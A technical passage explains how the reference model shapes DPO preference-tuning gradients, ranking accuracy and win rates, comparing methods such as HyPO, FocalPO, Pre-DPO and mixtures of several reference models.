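The reference margin, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one under the reference model. The policy margin, $\Delta_\theta$, is the same difference under the policy.

The DPO loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, so the gradient over the whole dataset is

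$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, w\, \nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta \,\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \Delta_\theta)\big)$$

For each pair, $\nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$ is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters widens the pair's margin fastest. The reference does not affect this direction. It affects only $w$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the pair counts. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls the reference a "data weight adjuster".

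When training starts from a copy of the reference, the policy and the reference have the same margin on each pair, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that a reference that misranks a pair pushes the sigmoid towards its flat end, where gradients are small. This can happen later in training but not at the first step, because at that point the policy misranks the pair in the same way and the two margins cancel.

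The weights on different pairs diverge as training moves the policy away from the reference. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, give an example with $\beta = 1$, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1. The reference makes the rejected answer 20 times as probable as the preferred one, and training has reduced that ratio to 2.7. The weight is now $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$, less than a quarter of its starting value, although the policy would still write the rejected answer more often. They call this early drop in weight premature satisfaction.

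If the signs of both margins are reversed, the reference margin is +3 and the policy margin is +1. The policy ranks this pair correctly, but by a smaller margin than the reference does, so the weight is 0.881. DPO gives this correctly ranked pair more than seven times the weight of the misranked one.

Whether this is a fault depends on what training is for. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the preferred answer's implicit reward already exceeds the rejected answer's by 2, which corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that a judge would prefer it. If the aim is to fit a reward to the labels, there is little left to learn from this pair. But users receive answers sampled from the policy, and sampling doesn't use the reference.

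### When a policy ranks a pair correctly

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how a perfectly trained policy would rank a pair. Let $\alpha$ be the share of people who prefer $y_w$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$, and putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

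If three people in four prefer $y_w$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. The ideal policy then ranks $y_w$ above the other answer unless the reference gives the other answer a log-probability more than about 11 nats higher. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is only 3, and the threshold falls to 1.1 nats.

A second theorem gives the loss at which the ranking changes. Let $c = -\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the number of nats by which the reference favours the rejected answer. The loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta + c))$, which falls as the policy margin rises and equals $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$ when the policy finds both answers equally likely. The policy therefore ranks the pair correctly exactly when

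$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x, y_w, y_l) \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

The loss starts at 0.693 on every pair. The table shows how far it must fall for references that are wrong by different amounts.

| Reference's error $c$, in nats | Loss needed at $\beta = 0.1$ | Pair's weight at that point | Loss needed at $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.644 |
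| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.474 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.313 |

At $c = 50$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the pair has lost nearly all its weight in the gradient by the time the ranking is about to change. A smaller $\beta$ preserves more of that weight, but the policy still has to move by the full 50 nats to change the ranking.

Together, the two theorems show that a policy can fit the preference labels perfectly and still rank a pair wrongly. The ideal policy ranks a pair correctly only if $\alpha$ exceeds $\sigma(\beta c)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this requires 73% agreement among raters when $c$ is 10, and 99.3% when $c$ is 50. If three raters in four prefer an answer whose log-probability under the reference is 50 nats lower than the alternative's, the ideal policy will still rank the pair wrongly.

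In the Great Wall example, the reference gave the short answer a log-probability 43 nats higher than the long one, although the labeller preferred the long one. Tuning narrowed the gap to 34 nats and halved the loss, from 0.693 to 0.341. The policy's ranking of the two answers would change only when the loss reached 0.013. That change is probably undesirable, since the policy would have to make one particular wording of the long answer as likely as the single word "No."

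Other losses have similar limits. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, uses a squared error that is zero when the policy margin exceeds the reference margin by exactly $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant chosen before training. If that amount is 5 nats and the reference margin is −20, a policy with zero loss has a margin of −15. As Chen and colleagues point out, training to zero loss then guarantees that the policy ranks the pair wrongly.

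The formula for the ideal policy also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) drops this assumption in an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't make the first answer more likely without making the second less likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the second answer, which is the best, the highest probability, 0.48. When 50 of 60 comparisons were between the first and third answers, DPO raised the first to 0.47 and lowered the second to 0.21, the lowest of the three. The average reward fell to 0.895, below the 1.0 of a policy that chooses at random. The ranking therefore also depended on how often each pair was compared, which isn't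 part of Chen and colleagues' formula.

### What happened in training

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of 14 language models released by early 2024. Most of the preference-tuned ones scored below 60% on common preference datasets. For two DPO models, the results include the SFT model that preceded them:

| Dataset | Zephyr 7B, SFT | Zephyr 7B, DPO | Tülu 2 7B, SFT | Tülu 2 7B, DPO |
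|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test set | 46.2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| Alpaca Farm | 41.5 | 42.1 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | 23.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 78.9 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 77.7 |

DPO changed the accuracy by less than one point in every case. Many scores are below 50% because preferred answers tend to be longer. Averaging the log-probability per token brings most of the low scores up to about 50%, but the change from SFT to DPO is still at most 1.4 points.

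The team also estimated the accuracy that perfect training could reach. Alpaca Farm has votes from four raters on each pair, which give a rough value for $\alpha$. For Zephyr, the estimated ideal accuracy ranged from 90% at $\beta = 10$ to 100% at $\beta = 0.01$, while the actual accuracy was 42%. The 90% estimate looks too high. The calculation treats a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which at $\beta = 10$ changes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of only 2. The ideal policy should then rank answers much as the SFT model does, and that model gets 41.5% right. For the ideal policy to reach 90%, the SFT model would have to favor the wrong answer by less than a factor of 2 in about half of all pairs, which seems unlikely for whole answers. The true gap between actual and ideal accuracy may therefore be smaller than the paper reports.

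The training experiments don't depend on this estimate. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' preferences, with three random seeds each. For 1,000 of the training pairs, they recorded whether the reference ranked each pair correctly and whether the policy did at each point in training. In the Pythia run that they describe in detail, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference's wrong rankings. The loss had still fallen steadily, mostly because the gap in implicit reward grew on pairs the policy already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The hardest pairs were much longer than the easy ones, which generally had a clearly better preferred answer.

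Chen and colleagues attribute this to the DPO objective, but the shrinking weights can't be the whole explanation. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair that the reference gets wrong by 10 nats still has more than half its starting weight when the policy is about to rank it correctly. If training fails to correct such pairs, the policy probably hasn't moved far enough from the reference, and most of the best GPT-2 and Pythia checkpoints came after a single pass through the data. Shrinking weights and too little training both make the final ranking resemble the reference's, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

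Results are similar for newer models. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured a ranking accuracy of 55.9% on held-out pairs.

### More correct rankings can mean worse answers

To vary the reference's influence, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference margin in the loss by a number $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \gamma\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\big]$$

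Ordinary DPO has $\gamma = 1$, while $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference from the loss. Other values are equivalent to raising the reference's probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and normalising them. The runs therefore, in effect, retrain the same starting model with different references.

Changing $\gamma$ also changes the weights at the first step to $\sigma(\beta(\gamma - 1)\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Pairs that the reference misranks start with weights above 0.5 when $\gamma = 0$, while pairs it ranks correctly get the higher weights when $\gamma = 2$.

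The team trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2, and GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 500 prompts from the training data. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy's parameters stayed close to the reference's. Once the parameters moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The same pattern appeared in a single ordinary DPO run, even though the loss on test data was still falling. Across the runs with different $\gamma$, the two measures moved together when $\gamma$ was at least 1.25, which gave the reference a strong influence.

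Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the model's ability to write, which it acquired mainly in pretraining. This is plausible because the loss depends only on answers already in the dataset, while the win rate depends on new answers that the policy writes. A policy can separate the recorded pairs very well and still be likely to write poor text that appears in none of them. They therefore don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Their training results also come from one dataset, so the distance at which ranking accuracy and win rate diverge may differ on other datasets.

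### HyPO: ignoring the reference where it favours the rejected answer

One way to correct more rankings without discarding the reference is to use it only on pairs that it ranks correctly. Yuan and colleagues do this with Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, which replaces the reference margin in the loss with zero whenever it is negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \max\{0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)\big]$$

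In their example, with a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, the weight rises from 0.119 to $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. The weight doesn't change for pairs whose reference margin is zero or positive.

They first checked whether a better reference would remove the need for this by computing the reference margins on the UltraFeedback training pairs for three versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model, an SFT model, and a model further tuned with SimPO, a preference-tuning method that uses no reference. The stronger models had negative margins less often, but about 45% of the SimPO model's margins were still negative. Length may account for part of that figure. The margins use total log-probabilities, while SimPO trains on the average per token, so a model could rank a pair correctly by SimPO's standard and still have a negative margin.

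In the cleanest comparison, DPO and HyPO started from the same SFT model, used it as the reference, and trained with identical settings. The HyPO model ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for the DPO model. When GPT-4 judged the two models' answers side by side, it preferred HyPO's 55.9% of the time. Training took about seven hours with either method.

In its full version, HyPO also uses the SimPO-tuned model as its reference and subtracts a further 10 nats from every pair's margin in the loss, so the policy must separate the answers more widely. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 results for Llama 3 8B, starting from the SFT model. In this test, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

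| Training method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| DPO with extra imitation of preferred answers | 26.1 | 21.9 |
| HyPO, SFT reference, no added margin | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| HyPO, SFT reference, added margin | 29.3 | 27.1 |
| HyPO, SimPO reference, no added margin | 33.2 | 32.5 |
| HyPO, SimPO reference, added margin | 34.7 | 33.6 |
| SimPO | 30.7 | 26.2 |

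Ignoring the negative margins raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.5 points, and switching to the SimPO-tuned reference raised it by about as much again. With the SFT model as the reference, HyPO scored below SimPO on this measure but above it on the raw win rate. The ablations don't include ordinary DPO with the SimPO-tuned reference, so we can't tell from them how much ignoring the negative margins still helps when the reference is better.

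The full version of HyPO beat all eight other methods on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, in all four settings with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Its average relative improvement over DPO was 41%. It also beat DPO and SimPO with Qwen 2.5 7B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, and with a different preference dataset. Yuan and colleagues write that HyPO maintained or improved performance on other tasks, but it scored below DPO on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in three of the four settings. The largest drop was from 54.7% to 49.7%.

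Premature satisfaction may not be the main reason for these gains. The controlled comparison used $\beta = 0.01$, where the DPO weight shrinks slowly. If the reference misranks a pair by 50 nats, the weight is still 0.38 when the policy is about to correct the ranking. HyPO also gives misranked pairs more weight from the first step. At this $\beta$, a pair with a reference margin of −100 starts at 0.73 under HyPO and 0.5 under DPO. A run that used HyPO's starting weights and then let them decay as in DPO could separate the two effects.

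HyPO also changes what the implicit reward means. The reference margin it uses for two answers depends on which one the labeller preferred, so no single reference model could produce its margins. Suppose the reference favours one answer by 10 nats and labellers are evenly split. DPO's ideal policy keeps the margin of 10, since the labels contain no evidence against it. HyPO uses a reference margin of 10 for half the labels and 0 for the other half, and minimising the combined loss gives a policy margin of 5. The log-ratio to the reference would then make it look as if labellers preferred the less likely answer, although they had no preference. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that scoring a HyPO model against its training reference recovers the labellers' reward, as it would for an ideal DPO model.

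### Whether misranked pairs are worth learning

A negative reference margin may also mean that the label is wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO can amplify such errors. In the Great Wall example, the labeller had overlooked a false claim about the Wall's width. At the tuned policy's margin of −34, DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.29 and HyPO gives it 0.97. HyPO therefore pushes the policy much harder towards the false answer.

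Difficult pairs are not all mislabelled, though. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reversed the labels on the 40% of pairs with the highest validation loss and found only marginal gains. If most of those labels had been wrong, reversing them should have helped much more. Larger models could use a greater share of the difficult pairs, which suggests that difficulty depends partly on the model's capacity. Training on half of the data, chosen to suit the model, still beat the other methods in that study.

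*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving misranked pairs less weight, which seems to contradict HyPO. The method multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by $p^{0.05}$, where $p = \sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$ is the predicted probability that a judge prefers $y_w$. At $p = 0.1$, this lowers a pair's weight in the gradient from 0.9 to 0.71. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the method raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7%, and that of a Mistral 7B SFT model from 20.6% to 22.5%. Giving misranked pairs more weight than DPO does produced worse results than DPO.

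The two methods define a misranked pair differently. FocalPO counts a pair as misranked if its preferred answer has the lower implicit reward, meaning training has moved the policy toward the rejected answer relative to the reference. In HyPO, a pair is misranked if the reference itself favours the rejected answer. With a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, $p$ is 0.88 at $\beta = 1$, so FocalPO counts the pair as correct although both models favour the rejected answer. At the start of training, $p$ is 0.5 for every pair, so FocalPO doesn't distinguish the pairs the reference misranks from the rest. Its results are therefore weak evidence against HyPO's extra weight on those pairs.

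### Why implicit rewards fall during training

Developers often plot the average implicit reward of preferred and rejected answers during DPO training. Both averages commonly fall, even as the gap between them widens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues explain this with an identity about answers sampled from the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

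The left side is the average implicit reward on the reference's answers. It is zero when the policy is identical to the reference and negative otherwise, because the divergence on the right is positive whenever the two differ. The two models appear in the opposite order from the KL penalty because the average here is over the reference's answers.

The average log-ratio can fall even when the log-ratio of the best answer rises. In the earlier three-answer example, the policy trained against the SFT model has a log-ratio of 0.43 for the correct answer and −0.26 for each of the others. The SFT model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, so the average log-ratio over its answers is $0.3 \times 0.43 - 0.7 \times 0.26$, or about −0.05. The average over the policy's own answers is +0.06.

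If the reference's samples are distributed like the preferred answers, those answers must lose log-probability on average during DPO. This roughly holds when developers make the reference by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers, as the original DPO paper recommends. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. When SFT came before DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries declined. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero.

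The identity allows for this difference. The average has to fall only over the base model's own continuations, many of which look nothing like the summaries in the dataset, so the dataset's summaries can gain probability at the expense of other text. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because skipping SFT also changed the model that training started from.

The identity also doesn't determine how far the rewards should fall. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) says DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero, far beyond the small decline in the three-answer example. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and according to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), it can concentrate on outputs that are already likely under the model. No labeller has compared those outputs, so a widening gap between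 the two reward curves doesn't show that they are good.

A developer who sees the preferred answers' reward fall should therefore check the policy's current answers before deciding that training has failed. A reward that stays above zero in a run without SFT doesn't show that the run is better, because it measures the change from a base model that seldom produced such answers.

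## Training against a base, SFT, stronger or mixed reference

Skipping SFT in the summarisation runs changed both the reference and the starting model, a flaw shared by many published comparisons. Since 2024 a few teams have kept the starting model fixed and changed only the reference, trying stronger models, already tuned models and mixtures of models. They disagree about how much the choice matters, partly because they set $\beta$ differently.

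### The SFT model as its own reference

For *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Liu, Liu and Cohan used DPO to train two SFT models with 7 billion parameters each. One, which they call mistral-7b, is the SFT stage of Zephyr, built on the Mistral 7B base model. The other, tulu-2-7b, is the SFT stage of Tülu 2, built on Llama 2. They trained both on UltraFeedback, about 64,000 pairs in which the preferred answer is the one GPT-4 scored highest out of four and the rejected answer is chosen at random from the other three. Each run made three passes through the data, and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

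They first used the SFT model as both starting point and reference, as is usual, and varied $\beta$. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback's validation pairs, both in per cent.

| $\beta$ | mistral-7b, win rate | mistral-7b, ranking accuracy | tulu-2-7b, win rate | tulu-2-7b, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5 | 8.50 | 43.9 |
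| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5 | 9.38 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3 | 9.96 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4 | 10.46 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5 | 7.86 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4 | degenerate | 68.0 |

Weakening the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference improved performance up to a point, then quickly hurt it. The best strengths were well below the 0.1 used for Zephyr and Tülu 2. A smaller Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters also did best at 0.02.

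Neither accuracy measure reflected the damage. Ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, and reward accuracy stayed between 72% and 78% at every $\beta$. But the probabilities of a few tokens changed. The end-of-answer token lost the most probability, and lost more at smaller $\beta$, so answers became longer. The KL penalty applies to whole answers, and Liu, Liu and Cohan point out that it does little to prevent an extreme change in a single token.

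### Stronger models as the reference

They then kept the same starting models and replaced the reference with a more capable one. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2.0 by itself, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scores 34.40.

| Policy and reference | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.005$ | Best result with its own SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
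| mistral-7b against Mistral v0.2 | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 | 16.25 |
| mistral-7b against Llama 3 | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 | 16.25 |
| tulu-2-7b against Mistral v0.2 | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate | 10.46 |
| tulu-2-7b against Llama 3 | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 | 10.46 |

With Mistral v0.2 as the reference, mistral-7b scored 4 points above its best result with its own SFT model as the reference. With Llama 3, a much stronger model, it scored about 1 point below that result. By contrast, tulu-2-7b improved slightly with Llama 3, but with Mistral v0.2 it scored lower than it had before any preference tuning.

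Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model in training. They note that mistral-7b and Mistral v0.2 come from the same base model, and that tulu-2-7b descends from Llama 2, a predecessor of Llama 3. Llama 2 and Llama 3 divide text into different tokens, so the resemblance can't depend on a shared vocabulary. DPO can be used with models whose tokens differ because it uses only the reference's total log-probability for each answer.

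The evidence for this rule is weak. It comes from only two policies and two references, and the references differ in size as well as family. AlpacaEval has about 800 prompts, so a win rate in this range has a standard error of more than a point, and tulu-2-7b's 0.7-point gain could be due to chance. The team also picked the best $\beta$ by its score on the test, which inflates all the best results. But mistral-7b's gain from Mistral v0.2 appears at each of the three values of $\beta$ that both sweeps tried, and tulu-2-7b's collapse at three settings is too large to be noise.

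Even in the successful pairing, the tuned model scored slightly below the reference's 20.55, so the reference may have helped mainly by being a good model to imitate.

### Why the best beta depends on the reference

With the SFT model as reference, the best $\beta$ was 0.01 or 0.02. With an outside reference, it was 1 in three of the four pairings. The DPO weight explains much of this. The weight on a pair is $\sigma(\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \Delta_\theta))$, and it falls to 5% when

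$$\Delta_\theta = \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{2.9}{\beta}$$

A pair has little further effect on training once the policy's margin exceeds the reference's by about 3 nats at $\beta = 1$, or about 290 nats at $\beta = 0.01$.

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, a large $\beta$ keeps it close to where it began. If the reference is instead a better model, training with the same $\beta$ moves the policy to that model's margins and keeps it there. A large $\beta$ is then useful because training becomes a kind of imitation of the better model.

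Suppose the starting model's margin on a pair is −5 nats. If a stronger reference has a margin of +10, the pair starts with a weight of almost 1 at $\beta = 1$. If the reference's margin is −20, the weight starts near zero and the policy learns almost nothing from the pair. At $\beta = 0.01$ the two starting weights are 0.54 and 0.46, so the reference has little effect early in training. A large $\beta$ makes the policy copy the reference on pairs where the reference favors the preferred answer more than the policy does, and ignore most other pairs. The policy also picks up the reference's mistakes, and Yuan and colleagues found that even strong references misrank many pairs.

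Comparing references at a single $\beta$ can therefore mislead. For mistral-7b, replacing the SFT model with Mistral v0.2 as the reference adds 5.6 points at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 0.9 at $\beta = 0.01$. The gain is 4.0 points when each reference has its best $\beta$. Using Llama 3 instead of the SFT model lowers the score by 3 points at $\beta = 0.1$, but by only 0.9 when each has its best $\beta$.

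This account also fits the exception, mistral-7b with Llama 3, which did best at $\beta = 0.01$, since an unsuitable reference should do the least harm when it has little influence. The account doesn't explain why tulu-2-7b collapsed against Mistral v0.2 at small values of $\beta$ but not at large ones.

### A reference that cannot see the prompt, and no reference

The same paper includes two tests in which mistral-7b trained against something weaker than its SFT model. In one, the reference was the SFT model's probability of the answer without the prompt, $p(y)$. This follows from using the probability of the prompt given the answer as the reward. By Bayes' rule

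$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p(y) + \log p(x)$$

and the last term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The implicit reward is then a measure of how much the prompt raises the answer's probability. In the other test there was no reference at all, so the reward was $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

| Training of mistral-7b | Win rate | Ranking accuracy | Average answer length | Best $\beta$ |
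|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 43.5 | 205 | – |
| DPO with the SFT model | 16.25 | 60.5 | 359 | 0.01 |
| SFT model without the prompt as reference | 13.63 | 60.2 | 389 | 0.01 |
| No reference | 12.84 | 69.7 | 745 | 100 |

Hiding the prompt from the reference lowered the score by 2.6 points, and removing the reference lowered it by 3.4. All three methods still scored far above the untuned model, so most of the gain came from the preference pairs.

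Without a reference, the best $\beta$ is 100, which looks strange beside 0.01. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the entropy bonus at a high $\beta$ keeps the model from degenerating. A more mechanical reason seems to be the weight on each pair, which is $\sigma(-\beta \Delta_\theta)$ without a reference. At $\beta = 100$, this weight drops below 1% once the policy favours the preferred answer by 0.05 nats, so training largely stops pushing the two answers apart once the policy ranks them correctly. A small $\beta$ would keep pushing them apart for hundreds of nats, with no reference to anchor the policy.

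### An already tuned model as the reference

A developer may not have a stronger model that resembles the policy. Pan and colleagues make one with Pre-DPO. They first tune the SFT model with DPO or SimPO. Then they train the original SFT model on the same pairs, using the tuned model as the reference. Both rounds start from the same model, so only the reference and the training settings differ.

They searched for the best $\beta$ and learning rate separately for each method. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

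| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO with that DPO model as reference | SimPO | Pre-DPO with that SimPO model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The second round beat the first in every case, by 2.5 points on average. Results on Arena-Hard were similar, with one small loss. Extra training doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Pan and colleagues gave ordinary DPO a second pass through the data, which takes as much training as Pre-DPO, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 35.2, compared with 39.3 for Pre-DPO.

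The starting weights show what the second round does differently. The first round's implicit reward gap on a pair is $g = \beta_1(\Delta_{\mathrm{tuned}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{SFT}})$, so at the start of the second round the pair's weight is

$$\sigma\big(\beta_2(\Delta_{\mathrm{tuned}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{SFT}})\big) = \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\, g\Big)$$

If both rounds use the same $\beta$, a pair's starting weight in the second round is the first round's predicted probability that a judge prefers the preferred answer. Pairs that the first round learned well get more weight, and pairs it failed to learn get less. For the Qwen2.5 SFT model, the best $\beta$ was 0.005 in the first round and 0.2 in the second, which is 40 times larger. A pair with a first-round reward gap of +0.1 then starts with a weight of 0.98, and one with a gap of −0.1 starts at 0.02, which is close to selecting some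 pairs for training and dropping others. Pan and colleagues describe this as favouring pairs that suit the model, but it could equally discard correctly labelled pairs that were hard to learn in the first round.

The theory of the optimum predicts almost no benefit here. As with the repeated updates to the reference discussed earlier, two ideal rounds equal one round with a smaller $\beta$, here given by

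$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{\beta_2}$$

For the Qwen2.5 SFT model this is 0.0049, nearly the same as the first round's 0.005, but the win rate rose by 2.6 points. The gain presumably comes from how a finite training run uses the data, since the ideal target hardly changed. Ordinary DPO might also have done better with a smaller $\beta$, since the search went no lower than 0.005, which was the best value for both SFT models.

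Pan and colleagues also split UltraFeedback into random halves, A and B, and trained a Qwen2.5 3B model on each. On half A, ordinary DPO scored 11.6, Pre-DPO with a reference tuned on A scored 13.9, and Pre-DPO with a reference tuned on B scored 12.9. On half B, ordinary DPO scored 13.9, Pre-DPO with the reference tuned on A scored 13.8, and Pre-DPO with the reference tuned on B scored 14.1. They conclude that a reference works best on the pairs it was tuned on. But ordinary DPO's scores on the two halves differed by 2.3 points, as much as the largest gain from Pre-DPO, so more runs are needed to support that conclusion.

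Liu, Liu and Cohan had tried almost the same procedure with mistral-7b. Their tuned reference scored 16.24, and retraining against it gave 16.75 at $\beta = 1$ but only 14.8 to 15.2 at the other four values. Testing only the first round's $\beta$ of 0.01 would have shown a loss. The best $\beta$ also rose in three of Pan and colleagues' four settings when a DPO-tuned model replaced the SFT model as reference.

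### How to mix several references

If several models are plausible references, a developer can penalise divergence from all of them. Give reference $\pi_k$ the weight $\alpha_k$, with weights that sum to one. The combined penalty is then

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \sum_k \alpha_k \log \pi_k(y \mid x)\Big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) - \log C(x)$$

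$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{C(x)} \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\alpha_k}, \qquad C(x) = \sum_y \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\alpha_k}$$

$C(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so penalising divergence from several references is the same as penalising divergence from one, the normalised geometric mean $\hat\pi$. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives this exact solution. In DPO, $C(x)$ cancels, so the mixture's margin is the weighted average of the references' margins.

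An earlier method, Multi-Reference Preference Optimization (MRPO), maximises a lower bound on the objective instead. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, give its effective reference as a weighted harmonic mean:

$$\tilde\pi(y \mid x) = \Big(\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}\Big)^{-1}$$

The three-answer example from earlier shows the effect of mixing. It has a base model that chats, an SFT model that refuses, and a reward of $\ln 2$ for the correct answer. With equal weights and $\beta = 1$, the results are:

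| | Chatty | Correct | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| SFT model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mixture, normalised | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Harmonic mixture, normalised | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Optimum with the geometric mixture | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Optimum with the harmonic mixture | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Both mixtures give the correct answer more probability than either model does, because it is the only answer on which the two models agree. With either model alone as the reference, the optimal policy was correct 46% of the time. This is the best case for mixing. If the models had agreed on a bad answer and disagreed on the good one, mixing would have made the reference worse.

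The harmonic mean penalises disagreement between references more than the geometric mean does. If two references give an answer log-probabilities of −40 and −60, the log of the geometric mean before normalising is −50, while the log of the harmonic mean is −59.3. For long answers, one reference that assigns the text a low probability can effectively determine the result.

A third approach, MDPO, computes a DPO loss for each reference and sums them with weights $\alpha_k$. This sum doesn't follow from the penalised objective. But $\sigma$ is nearly linear around zero, so when $\beta$ times the margins is small, the summed losses give each pair about the same weight as the geometric mixture would.

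### Seven references for a small policy

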